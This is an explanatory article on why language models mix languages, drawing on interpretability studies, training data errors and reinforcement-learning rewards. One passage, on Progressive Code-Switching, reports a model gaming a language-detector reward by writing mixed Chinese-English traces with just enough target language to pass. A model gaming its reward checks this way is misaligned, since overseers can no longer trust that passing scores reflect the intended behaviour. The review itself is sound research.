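Forum users have proposed other causes. One Chinese user thinks OpenAI fine-tuned the model on a polluted dataset, which is possible, but gives no evidence. Another blames broken text encoding, which is unlikely because misread bytes would hardly produce readable advertisements in both Chinese and Thai. OpenAI's support staff asked the users for request numbers and did not name a cause. A thread on OpenAI's forum about a gambling phrase in a chat title was still active on 27 November 2026.

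Polluted tokens are a poor explanation for a fault in DeepSeek's V3.1 model in 2025. A programmer reported in *Deepseek3.1 bugs* that the model often inserted the character 极, meaning "extreme", into file paths, which made the paths invalid. The model's discussion page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, also has a thread about the problem. DeepSeek (2025) released an update, V3.1-Terminus, on 22 September and promised "fewer CN/EN mix-ups & no more random chars". In the update's model card, DeepSeek also mentions "occasional abnormal characters" that users had reported.

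DeepSeek thus confirmed a fault of this general kind, though neither text mentions 极 or gives a cause. The programmer wrote that Terminus fixed the file paths. The explanation proposed for the lottery slogans doesn't apply to 极, because it is an ordinary Chinese character and DeepSeek's vocabulary contains very few spam tokens.

### Fine-tuning examples in the wrong language

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on example prompts with good answers. The loss is usually the same as in pretraining, so the model learns to copy whatever language the answers are in, and a mistake in the examples can teach it to answer in the wrong language. Many models then go through reinforcement learning, which can affect language mixing in other ways.

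This appears to have happened to Claude Opus 4.6, whose early versions answered some English prompts in other languages. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic investigated the problem by studying the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes at each token before producing the logits.

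A natural language autoencoder translates these numbers into readable text. It has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. One part receives an activation $h$ and writes a short description $z$. The other part reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation, giving $\hat h(z)$. Anthropic trained the two together to make the average of

$$\|h-\hat h(z)\|^2$$

as small as possible. A description scores well if it contains enough information to rebuild the numbers.

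The team first applied this to the vodka prompt that the model had answered in Russian. The descriptions already mentioned Russian at tokens before "vodka", when the model had not yet processed that word. The model also still answered in Russian after the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The word "vodka" was therefore not necessary for the switch, although something else in the prompt may have suggested Russian.

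Next they examined five conversations in which the model had switched languages, one each to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and counted how often the descriptions named each language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual answer well before the model wrote anything in it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. They often portrayed the user as a non-native English speaker.

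This led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated foreign prompts in the fine-tuning data into English but left the answers in the original language. They later found examples that fit.

A training example might pair the English translation of a Russian question about the night train from Kazan to Moscow with the original Russian answer. To predict the first word of that answer, the model has to infer from the English text that the answer will be in Russian. Place names are one clue, and phrasing that survived the translation may be another. With enough of these pairs, the model learns to detect signs of a user's native language and to answer in it. An ordinary English prompt may contain similar signs by chance, which could lead the model to produce foreign words.

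The descriptions alone would be weak evidence, because they can contain invented details. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, includes a description that attributes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that doesn't contain it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions were more often correct about broad themes than specific details, and about claims repeated at several tokens than isolated ones. The language counts reflect repeated themes of this kind. Still, five conversations is a small sample, and the team chose them because the model had switched languages.

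Finding the malformed examples is much stronger support, because the researchers had predicted what they would look like. The summary says that these data "caused" the switching, while the technical paper says only that they corroborated the hypothesis. A direct test would be to repeat the fine-tuning without the malformed pairs and see whether the switching stopped. Neither account describes such a test or says how many malformed pairs there were.

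In the malformed pairs, the language changes once, between the prompt and the answer. Training on them would teach a model to reply entirely in Russian, but it would not obviously teach a model to put one Arabic word in an English sentence. The closer match in the training data for this single-word mixing is a page like the classroom exercise, where 剃须刀 appears in the middle of an English sentence.

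## What happens inside the model when it switches

When a model fills the gap in "check ___ the array", it computes the logits of "inside" and داخل after many intermediate steps. Researchers can read and change the numbers at each step, which shows roughly where a foreign word gets its score.

### From shared meaning to words of one language

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Meta's Llama 3 8B has 32 of them. Each layer adds two vectors to the one it receives:

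$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + A^{l} + F^{l}$$

Here $h^l$ is the hidden state after layer $l$. $A^l$ comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and $F^l$ comes from a feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model computes the logits by comparing the hidden state at the newest position with a stored vector for every token in the vocabulary.

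The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes three phases. Early layers depend heavily on the input language, middle layers represent meaning in a form shared across languages, and the last layers turn that meaning into words of one language. For the gap in the code comment, the middle layers would represent something like "in the interior of", and only later layers would make "inside" much more likely than داخل.

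Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, tested the order of these steps with activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another. They looked for sentences that a model translated well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, and badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They copied the hidden state at the last token of the successful prompt into the failing run, one layer at a time, and checked how the output changed. They also tried states from prompts about a different sentence. If one of those works equally well, the effect can't come from the sentence's content.

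In Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 34 layers, copying an internal state from a prompt that asked for English had almost no effect before layer 15. By layer 16, it switched most outputs to English, and a state from an unrelated sentence worked just as well. Between 68% and 94% of outputs ended up in English, depending on the language pair.

Content followed one layer later. On a multiple-choice reading test, Qian and Scherrer copied the model's internal states from a language in which it answered correctly into one in which it failed. Accuracy was 22% when they copied the states at layer 16 and 71% when they copied them at layer 17. When the states came from unrelated questions, accuracy levelled off at about 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

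Languages other than English mostly took effect at layers 22 to 24, and less reliably. Copied states switched up to 44% of outputs from Khmer to Chinese, but only 8% between Ukrainian and Russian. The order was the same in two other models:

| Model | Layers | Switch to English | Content | Other target language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
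| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

Qian and Scherrer conclude that the models start from English as a default and settle on the final language late. The patching shows that English becomes available earlier than other languages, but it doesn't quite establish English as the default on its own, because the early switch to English came from prompts that asked for English. The experiment also changed only one position in the prompt, so it would have missed a language signal elsewhere. All three models were base models, without the fine-tuning that makes a chatbot.

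Other work also points to the late layers. In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) searched the feed-forward networks for neurons (single units) that are active mainly for one language. In Llama 3.1 8B, these neurons cluster in layers 17 to 28, and words of the target language mostly emerge in layers 25 to 30. They then switched off the neurons for the language of a question and boosted those for another language. With six simple questions in 21 languages, the model answered in the chosen language up to 55% of the time. For example, it answered the German question "Wie geht es dir heute?" ("How are you today?") in Japanese.

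Gurgurov and colleagues also gave models 70 English questions and switched off the neurons for one major language after another. The models fell back on the next most probable language. Weakening the signal for one language can therefore be enough to make a model switch to another, even when nothing in the prompt points to it. The test doesn't show whether such weakening happens without outside intervention.

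*Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) reports that language-specific information is strongly recoverable at every layer of Llama 3.2 1B. The model could still choose its output language late, because information can be present in a layer long before it affects which word comes out. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, models develop a shared space for meaning even when English does not dominate their training data, so English may not be essential as a middle step.

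### When the change to the target language fails

*Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (Nie, Schmid and Schütze, 2025) was the first study to look inside a model for the cause of language confusion. The researchers studied Llama 3 8B, which often answers in English when the prompt is in another language. They gave it the monolingual prompts from the Language Confusion Benchmark and used fastText to find the confusion point in each faulty answer, the position of the first token in the wrong language.

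Nie and colleagues first tested how much depends on that one token. They replaced it with the token produced by a version of Llama 3 8B with multilingual fine-tuning, which almost always answers in the right language. The share of lines in the right language, averaged over the 14 languages other than English, rose from 36% to 71%. One wrong token therefore often switches the text after it to the wrong language, as one would expect, since the model generates each token based on the ones before it.

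Most of these failures involved much more than a stray word. Before the replacement, 32% of the answers that should have been in a language other than English were in the right language throughout, and 36% of all lines were in the right language. If answers have similar numbers of lines, only about 5% of the lines in the failing answers were in the right language. The results therefore apply mainly to answers that are in English almost from the start.

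To see where the change of language fails, Nie and colleagues used TunedLens, a tool that converts the hidden state at any layer into a ranking of likely next tokens. They counted the English and target-language tokens among the top ten at the position just before each confusion point. They did this for Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Turkish, and repeated it for answers that stayed in the right language.

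In the early and middle layers, English tokens dominated in both correct and faulty cases, even when the answer came out correctly in Arabic. In the last few layers, target-language tokens rose steeply and overtook the English ones in the correct cases, but stayed below them in the faulty cases.

The two groups of answers looked alike until the late layers. This model seems to fail because it doesn't make a late change from English to the target language. The difference in the very last layer is less informative. It was expected, because the researchers had sorted the answers by output language.

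Next they looked for the neurons responsible. Each feed-forward neuron adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, multiplied by how active the neuron is. If $v$ is that contribution and $x$ is the hidden state without it, the neuron's importance for a token $w$ is

$$\text{Imp}(v) = \log p(w \mid x+v) - \log p(w \mid x)$$

A neuron with a high score makes the wrong-language token more likely. Llama 3 8B has 14,336 neurons in each layer, and the most important ones were concentrated in the final layers.

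Nie and colleagues then set 100 of the model's about 459,000 neurons to zero while it wrote. The result depended heavily on which neurons they chose. Switching off those that most often appeared among the important ones left the share of correct lines at 36%, while choosing by total importance raised it to 67%. The best method compared the model with its multilingual version and picked the neurons whose importance had fallen most, which raised the share to 78%.

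The table shows the share of lines in the right language for some of the languages:

| Language | Original model | Wrong token replaced | 100 neurons off | Multilingual version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arabic | 33.7% | 74.8% | 85.5% | 98.7% |
| Chinese | 23.4% | 64.1% | 89.4% | 93.8% |
| Italian | 39.8% | 87.5% | 95.3% | 100.0% |
| Japanese | 17.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% | 95.8% |
| Korean | 23.6% | 48.6% | 40.3% | 100.0% |
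| Average of 14 languages | 35.7% | 71.4% | 77.8% | 97.9% |

The side effects were small. Accuracy on XNLI, a multilingual test of whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 46.4% to 44.9%, and accuracy on sentiment classification hardly changed. The text also became slightly more predictable to a separate language model, which the researchers take as a sign of fluency.

Nie and colleagues wrote in their preprint that the edit was on par with multilingual fine-tuning for most languages, then changed "most" to "many" in the published version. Even "many" is generous, because the edited model's share of correct lines came within five percentage points of the multilingual version's in only three of the 14 languages: Chinese, Italian and Portuguese. The best selection method also requires a version of the model in which fine-tuning has already nearly solved the problem.

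A missing late switch out of English can't easily explain Arabic or Chinese words in English answers. If the middle layers lean towards English, an English answer doesn't need that switch. Consistent with this, Llama 3 8B wrote 99.8% of its lines in English when prompted in English. Something else must cause the model to leave English when a foreign word appears in an English answer.

### When meaning outweighs language

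*How Do Language Models Speak Languages?*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, offers an account of switching in both directions. It describes two interacting processes, one that keeps the output in the target language and one that represents the meaning of the response across languages. Switching tends to happen when the second process becomes too influential and weakens control over the language. The researchers identified small groups of neurons that help the model keep track of the intended language, and fine-tuning only these neurons reduced unintended switching.

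This would explain why many stray words have the right meaning. Suppose that "inside" and داخل fit the meaning equally well and the whole gap of 4 points between their invented logits comes from the language process, which favours all English words by that amount. If its influence falls by half, the gap shrinks to 2 points and the probability of داخل rises from 1.4% to 9.6%. The Arabic word becomes more likely although its meaning fits no better than before. (Real models don't add up two separate scores this neatly.)

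Lottery slogans, by contrast, don't fit the meaning of the surrounding text, so a strong meaning process should make them less likely. The two-process account is therefore a more plausible explanation for داخل and 加工 than for the spam in Codex.

### Signs of the other language before a switch

If a foreign language's influence builds up over several tokens, it should leave a trace before the first foreign word. Researchers at Alibaba looked for one with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild a model's hidden states as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features, and some correspond to recognizable things, such as a language.

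To find features for Chinese, the *SASFT* team compared how active each feature $s$ was on Chinese text and on text in other languages:

$$\nu_s = \mu_s - \gamma_s$$

Here $\mu_s$ is the average activation on Chinese and $\gamma_s$ the average on the other languages. The features with the highest $\nu_s$ are the most specific to Chinese. The team then collected answers in which five models had switched to Chinese by mistake. At the tokens before the switch, they measured the Chinese feature's pre-activation, which is its value before the autoencoder sets negative values to zero.

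In all five models, the average value rose gradually over the preceding tokens. *Qwen-Scope*, a later report from Alibaba's Qwen team, presents the same analysis and suggests that an abnormally high value may be a precursor to a switch. This fits Anthropic's findings on Claude Opus 4.6, in which descriptions of the model's activations mentioned Russian or Korean well before it wrote in either language.

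A rise in the Chinese feature just before the first Chinese token is expected, because the hidden state at that position produces the token. The rise over earlier tokens is more informative. But the curves average only answers that switched, and a rise is a useful warning sign only if it is also rare in answers that don't switch. The feature may often rise without any Chinese appearing, for example when a text mentions Beijing.

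The researchers therefore tested whether the feature affects the outcome. At the token before the switch, they subtracted the feature's direction $d$ from the hidden state $x$ in the final layer and let the model continue:

$$x' = x - \lambda d$$

Fewer answers switched to Chinese as the coefficient $\lambda$ increased. Subtracting an English feature had little effect, so it is unlikely that just any disturbance of the hidden state would reduce switching. The Chinese feature seems to contribute to the switch.

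A strong reduction required a large $\lambda$. *SASFT* suggests that this may be because Chinese features are also present in earlier layers, which a change to the final layer does not affect. Large changes can damage a model's other abilities, so *SASFT* instead uses the features as a signal during fine-tuning.

The measurements so far concern answers in languages other than English, but *Qwen-Scope* also includes a case with an English prompt, in which a Qwen3 model mixed Chinese into its English answer. When the researchers ranked the model's features by how active they were, a Chinese-language feature, number 6159, stood out. Suppressing it removed the Chinese and left an English answer. This is the same kind of switching that ChatGPT users reported, but it's a single example that the team chose as an illustration.

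Features may also not fully explain how a model sets its language. Qian and Scherrer tried to use features from Gemma to reproduce the early switch to English. Adding or removing the selected features left 0% to 5% of outputs in English, the same as with no intervention, while copying the full hidden state put 76% to 97% of outputs into English.

For closely related languages such as Norwegian and Swedish, however, they found that changing a few features at the last token didn't change the output language, even though those features captured over 90% of the difference between the two languages' average hidden states. A feature that identifies a language therefore doesn't always control the output language, and finding out whether it does requires a test like subtracting the Chinese feature.

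The quality of the autoencoder also matters. Qian and Scherrer scored how closely each autoencoder rebuilt the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, where 1 is perfect. Those for Gemma scored 0.90 to 0.96, while those from *Qwen-Scope* scored only 0.45 to 0.73. The Qwen features therefore leave out much of the hidden state, possibly including some of what controls the language.

*Latent Mechanisms of Code-Switching in Large Language Models*, a 2026 study, used a related tool, the cross-layer transcoder, which finds features that can act on several layers. It compared three ways of choosing language features in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. All three could steer the output language, but choosing features by how often they are active worked best overall, ahead of choosing them by how strongly they are active.

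### Why some tokens have an advantage

The last step, from hidden state to logits, can favour some languages by itself. Each token $i$ has an output vector $e_i$, and its logit is the dot product of that vector with the final hidden state $h$. Zhang and colleagues split this product into three factors:

$$z_i = h \cdot e_i = \|h\| \, \|e_i\| \cos(h, e_i)$$

The norm $\|h\|$ is the length of the hidden state, which is the same for every candidate token at a given position. The cosine measures how closely the directions of the two vectors match, from −1 to 1. The norm $\|e_i\|$ is the length of the token's vector, which is set during training and doesn't depend on the text.

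A token with a long vector can therefore get the highest logit even when another token's vector is closer in direction to $h$. Suppose that $\|h\|$ is 30. A Thai token with norm 1.0 and cosine 0.40 has a logit of $30 \times 1.0 \times 0.40 = 12.0$. A Chinese token with norm 1.2 and cosine 0.35 has a logit of 12.6, which makes it 1.8 times as likely. A longer vector raises the logit only when the cosine is positive, and lowers it when the cosine is negative. A large norm therefore helps mainly foreign tokens that already fit to some extent, such as words with the right meaning.

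Dividing each logit by $\|e_i\|$ removes the effect. Zhang and colleagues show one confusion point in Qwen3-8B where this adjustment moved high-ranking wrong-language tokens out of the top ten. They used the adjusted scores to train the Language Confusion Gate, a filter that blocks unwanted scripts.

To see which languages have long vectors, they took the longest 5% of token vectors in each model's vocabulary and calculated what share of each group of tokens fell in that 5%. If length were unrelated to script, each group's share would be close to 5%.

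| Model | Chinese and Japanese | Latin script | Other scripts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.7% | 4.6% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.5% | 5.5% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.4% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.9% | 5.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-OSS | 0.0% | 7.0% | 0.0% |

Long vectors are rare among tokens in other scripts, such as Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai. This could help explain why Chinese characters and Latin letters turn up in text in those languages. Of the four models given the translation test, Qwen3-8B has the largest share of long Chinese and Japanese vectors and the highest rate of answers with such characters, at 4.5%. Gemma 3 12B has the smallest share and the lowest rate, at 0.2%. The other two models don't fit this pattern, since Llama produced such answers more often than Qwen3-30B despite its smaller share.

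GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, is a clearer exception. None of its Chinese or Japanese tokens are in the longest 5%, but it still put characters from those languages into 0.38% of its answers to programming problems in Arabic and Hebrew.

The main limit, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, is that differences in vector length can't explain confusion between English and Chinese, which both have many tokens with long vectors, or between two languages whose tokens both have short ones. The imbalance should also make Arabic words less likely in English answers, since it favours "inside" over داخل. Long vectors may add to contamination in Thai or Hebrew text, but the cases that English-speaking users report need another explanation.

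### How close the right language is

Zhang and colleagues also examined what Qwen3-8B could have written in place of the foreign token. They use "confusion point" more broadly than Nie and colleagues do, to mean any position where the decoding procedure could pick a token in a different language from the previous token. They collected such positions from their translation test.

At 56.74% of these points, the wrong-language token ranked first, so always choosing the most probable token would produce the wrong language there. But at 99.29% of the points, at least one of the top three tokens was in the right language.

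The two percentages exactly match 80 and 140 cases out of 141, so the sample may have been that small. If so, the first figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, while the second would remain above 95% even allowing for sampling error. Both figures come from a single model writing in languages other than English, so they could differ for English answers.

The result is encouraging for remedies that change which token is chosen. If a program removes the wrong-language tokens at a confusion point, the model almost always has a highly ranked candidate left in the right language, without any retraining. But the count includes any token in the right language, so a Thai token ranked third may still be a poor translation.

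## Why reasoning models mix languages

Reasoning models mix languages more than ordinary chat models do, mostly in the reasoning trace rather than the final answer. In Li and colleagues' mathematics test, QwQ-32B-Preview used some English on 77.4% of the Chinese problems, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model from the same family, did so on 8.8%. Much of this difference probably comes from how developers train models to reason.

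### A reward for the right answer only

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. For a mathematics problem, the program can compare the final number in the answer with the known solution.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero this way, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. Each answer earned a reward $r_i$ for a correct result and for putting the trace between the right markers. The training algorithm then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

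$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}$$

Training makes an answer more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct, the correct answers get $A = 1.73$ and the wrong ones get $-0.58$. Each value applies to the whole output, including the trace. If a Chinese trace with English words in it ends in the correct answer, training reinforces the English words along with the rest of the output.

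The reward doesn't depend on language, so on average it favours mixed traces only if they are right more often than unmixed ones. Even a slight advantage should make mixing spread. DeepSeek included a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, which would tend to preserve old language habits. But the penalty's weight was only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so a slow drift could continue.

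Li and colleagues examined checkpoints of a small model saved at successive points during reinforcement learning. Language mixing increased as training continued, and among answers to the same question, those that mixed languages scored better. But they call their claim about reinforcement learning preliminary because they had no pair of large models that differed only in this stage.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) reports a more controlled test. The researchers first fine-tuned a model to reason sometimes in English and sometimes in Chinese, and to behave differently in each. They then trained it for 200 steps, rewarding only correct answers. The model shifted towards Chinese reasoning, even on a type of prompt that was not used in the reward training. This shows that rewarding correctness can change the language a model reasons in, but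 the researchers had already trained this model to link language with behaviour.

A model can also learn to mix languages without any reinforcement learning of its own. DeepSeek made smaller reasoning models by distillation, which means fine-tuning an existing model on a stronger model's outputs. In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) gave models logic puzzles in six languages and measured mixing in the traces as the entropy of the languages detected line by line. Distillation raised the average entropy for Llama 3.3 70B from 0.07 to 0.23, but only from 0.00 to 0.01 on English puzzles.

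### DeepSeek's language reward

Training took R1-Zero from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME, an American mathematics competition, but its traces were hard to read and sometimes combined English and Chinese. DeepSeek attributes the mixing to the underlying model's training on several languages, especially those two. For the successor, DeepSeek-R1, the company first fine-tuned on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. During reinforcement learning it then added a language-consistency reward, the share of words in the trace that are in the target language:

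$$\text{Reward}_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{Num}(\text{Words}_{\text{target}})}{\text{Num}(\text{Words})}$$

DeepSeek scored each reasoning trace by the fraction of its words that were in the target language, and added this score directly to the other rewards. A 1,000-word trace with 50 foreign words gets 0.95, and one with a single foreign word gets 0.999.

The effect of one stray word then depends on the other answers in the group. Suppose again that a correct answer is worth 1 point. If half of the 16 answers are wrong, the standard deviation is about 0.5, and one foreign word in 1,000 changes $A$ by only about 0.002. If all 16 are right and the other 15 traces are clean, that word is the only difference in the group, and its trace gets $A = -3.9$. By this arithmetic, the reward discourages stray words mainly on questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong.

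To test the reward's effect, DeepSeek trained a distilled model with 7 billion parameters both with and without it. Language consistency gradually deteriorated without the reward and stayed stable with it. The reward left mathematics results comparable and made coding results slightly worse. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people find the output easier to read. The experiment is weak evidence that mixing languages helps reasoning, although later papers often cite it for that, because the loss was slight and appeared in only one of two subjects, in one small model.

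The reward didn't eliminate mixing in DeepSeek-R1. In Li and colleagues' test, R1 switched languages on 27.1% of the Chinese problems, compared with 10.9% for R1-Zero. Li and colleagues suggest that this may be because they always took the model's most probable token. But only 0.38% of R1's tokens were in the wrong language, compared with 0.82% of R1-Zero's, so R1 switched more often but more briefly. Since the reward measures the share of words in the right language, not the number of switches, R1 did better on what DeepSeek had trained it to improve.

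Other developers have used stricter rules. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a penalty that applies when the prompt is entirely in English but the trace or answer contains non-English tokens. The response then gets the lowest score in its batch minus 10, however few those tokens are. A looser rule can fail badly. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) examines models that are rewarded when a language detector classifies the response as a whole as being in the target language. When the researchers added a second reward for good reasoning, one method often produced traces full of Chinese and English words, with just enough of the target language to pass the detector.

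### When models switch

Li and colleagues read QwQ-32B-Preview's traces and found four common patterns of language mixing. Most often, the model switched for a short phrase that is more precise or takes fewer tokens in the other language. In a Chinese sentence about division by zero, for example, it wrote "undefined", which is one token where the Chinese equivalents take two. The model also used English for technical terms such as "Pythagorean identity", and for stock phrases like "wait a minute" and "Final Answer". Sometimes it switched languages completely after getting stuck, though it often failed to solve the problem in the second language too.

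One of their examples switches languages in the opposite direction. In an English passage about geometry, the model wrote "scaled by the ratio of 相似 triangles", where 相似 means "similar". The word fits its sentence, as داخل did in the code comments.

Models also mix languages more on harder problems. All ten models that Wang and colleagues compared on school and university subjects did so more in college mathematics than in elementary mathematics. Simple comparisons of accuracy between mixed and unmixed traces are therefore misleading, because mixed traces come disproportionately from hard problems, which models get wrong more often whatever language they use.

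### Does mixing improve the answer?

To test whether mixing languages improves answers, Li and colleagues blocked QwQ-32B-Preview from switching to the other language as it wrote. On Chinese versions of the 500 problems in MATH500, a standard mathematics test, accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, a net loss of 28 problems. The paper's abstract gives this figure but omits that it applies only to Chinese prompts. On English prompts, the model used Chinese so rarely that there was almost nothing to block.

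The result reversed on fill-in questions from the Chinese university entrance examination, where the model did better when restricted to Chinese than when free to switch. Li and colleagues think the model's knowledge of this material is better in Chinese, but that it still habitually switches to English. They acknowledge that blocking tokens may itself reduce accuracy, in which case the 5.6 points would overstate the benefit of mixing.

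They then trained a small network to predict from the model's activations whether a particular switch would help, and used it to allow, block or force switches. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.9 on the examination questions. The gains varied between random splits of the data, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 2.1 points, so they are only suggestive evidence that well-chosen switches help.

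Wang and colleagues restricted the reasoning traces of three distilled DeepSeek models to particular scripts but left the final answers unrestricted. The models solved puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. On Hindi puzzles, reasoning in Latin script raised accuracy by 44% to 115%, depending on the model. (The figure in the paper's introduction is "up to 110%".) These gains are relative, so a rise from 20% to 40% of puzzles solved is a 100% gain. Reasoning in Latin or Chinese script also improved accuracy on Arabic and Japanese puzzles.

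| Study | Prompts | Trace restricted to | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues | Chinese, MATH500 | Chinese | 5.6 points lower |
| Li and colleagues | Chinese, entrance examination | Chinese | Higher |
| Wang and colleagues | Hindi, puzzles | Latin script | 44% to 115% higher (relative) |
| Wang and colleagues | Hindi, puzzles | Hindi's own script | Lowest of all settings |
| Wang and colleagues | English, puzzles | Latin script | About the same |

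Wang and colleagues' results mainly support reasoning in a language the model is good at, though people sometimes cite them in favour of mixing. Allowing Latin and Chinese script together was no better than allowing just one of them. The results for Hindi therefore fit those for the entrance examination. A restriction helps when it moves the model into a stronger language for the task, and hurts when it moves the model into a weaker one or takes away useful terms.

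Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, found a case of this without blocking any tokens. They gave models mathematics problems at four levels of difficulty and told them to think and answer in the language of the problem. A distilled DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters solved 4.5% of the easiest problems in Swahili and 35.7% of those one level harder. The share of its traces in Swahili fell from 89.9% to 1.9% between the two levels. The model apparently did better on the harder problems because it had mostly stopped reasoning in Swahili.

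The one remaining disagreement is about restricting the trace to Chinese, which reduced accuracy in Li and colleagues' mathematics test but made little difference to Wang and colleagues' puzzles. The difference may come from the models. QwQ-32B-Preview switches languages far more often than the distilled DeepSeek models, so the restriction could reduce its accuracy more. The subject may matter too, because mathematics has many more English technical terms than puzzles about knights.

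### Accurate switches and dense ones

A third study compared kinds of mixing. Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, collected 14,000 reasoning traces from 17 models in 23 languages, a collection they call CORE. They had another language model rate whether each switch used a word with the right meaning. They also measured how densely a trace switches. If $S(i,i+1)$ is 1 when two neighbouring tokens are in different languages and 0 otherwise, the density of a trace with $n$ tokens is

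$$\text{I-Index} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} S(i,i+1)$$

Suppose an English trace has 100 tokens, 10 of them Chinese. If the Chinese tokens form a single block in the middle, there are two switches and the index is 0.02. If each Chinese token has English on both sides, there are 20 switches and the index is 0.20, although the trace contains the same amount of Chinese.

In CORE, accurate switching was associated with correct answers, while the density of switching had no significant effect. A second, larger set contained 80,532 responses from three models and 120 fine-tuned versions of them, to questions in seven languages including Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba. In this set, accurate switching was again associated with correct answers, but dense switching was associated with wrong ones, which is the result often quoted. English had the largest effect, as the odds of a correct answer were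 about 1.9 times as high when the trace was mainly in English as when it was mainly in the language of the prompt.

These are only associations, even though the statistical model controlled for differences between models, languages and questions. A model that is losing track of a problem might both switch languages erratically and get the answer wrong. *x1* (2026) also links more mixing to slightly better results, but the differences are well under one percentage point.

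None of this gives much reason to want foreign words in English traces. Models switch to a stronger language, which is usually English, and Wang and colleagues found no loss from keeping English reasoning in Latin script. Lin and Jurgens excluded English prompts from their measurements in CORE because such prompts rarely cause switching.

### Instructions about the language of the trace

A user might tell the model which language to think in. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, using AIME problems in 11 languages. The table shows how often a distilled DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters thought in the requested language. Each range shows how the results varied with the language of the question.

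| Language requested | Traces in that language |
| --- | --- |
| English | 93–100% |
| Chinese | 88–96% |
| Russian | 80–100% |
| German | 7–96% |
| French | 0–30% |
| Japanese | 0–25% |

The model mostly reasoned in English when told to use French, and in Chinese when told to use Japanese. When the researchers wrote the first words of the reasoning trace in the requested language, the average language match rose from 46% to 98%, but accuracy fell from 26% to 17%.

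*ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested the instruction "respond only in {Chinese} language, no other language is allowed", varying the language between prompts. All six models complied in more than 27% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 complied every time. This seems to conflict with Qi and colleagues' observation that the full DeepSeek-R1 also tends to think in English when told to use French. The two groups used different wordings and sets of questions, which may explain the difference. Both used programs that identify the main language of a text, so even a perfect score doesn't rule out stray words. The tests cover only open models, since companies such as OpenAI did not release the full traces of theirs.

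In Shafique and Marchisio's test from August 2026, Qwen3-30B-Thinking produced no Arabic traces at any level of difficulty, despite being told to. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (September 2026) concludes from earlier studies that models follow language instructions far more reliably in the answer than in the trace. It attributes this to models' limited ability to reason at length in their weaker languages, rather than a failure to follow instructions.

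The distilled DeepSeek model's results support that explanation. It wrote 97.9% of its traces for the easiest Bengali problems in Bengali, but only 1.6% at the next level, so it could follow the instruction when the problems were easy. But capacity can't be the only limit. Kwon and colleagues also told models to reason in English capital letters, which requires no other language, and none of the six models ever did. Averaged over all six kinds of instruction, models complied in 15.6% of traces and 57.3% of answers. Qi and colleagues' results suggest that an instruction to reason in English, where capacity is rarely the problem, usually keeps the trace mainly in English.

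### What reaches the final answer

Most people read only the answer, so language mixing in the trace matters to them mainly if it spreads to the answer. It could, because the model computes each token of the answer from text that includes the trace. The correctness reward does little to prevent this, since a numerical answer can be correct whatever the language around it. Other stages of training do more to prevent it. For example, when DeepSeek trained R1 to be helpful, it scored only the final summary, not the trace.

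Wang and colleagues found that answers stayed mostly in the language of the prompt even when the traces were mixed. Shafique and Marchisio show that this depends on the model. They counted in how many of eight languages a model used the requested language less than 90% of the time on the hardest problems:

| Model | Trace | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
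| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct (no trace) | – | 1 of 8 |
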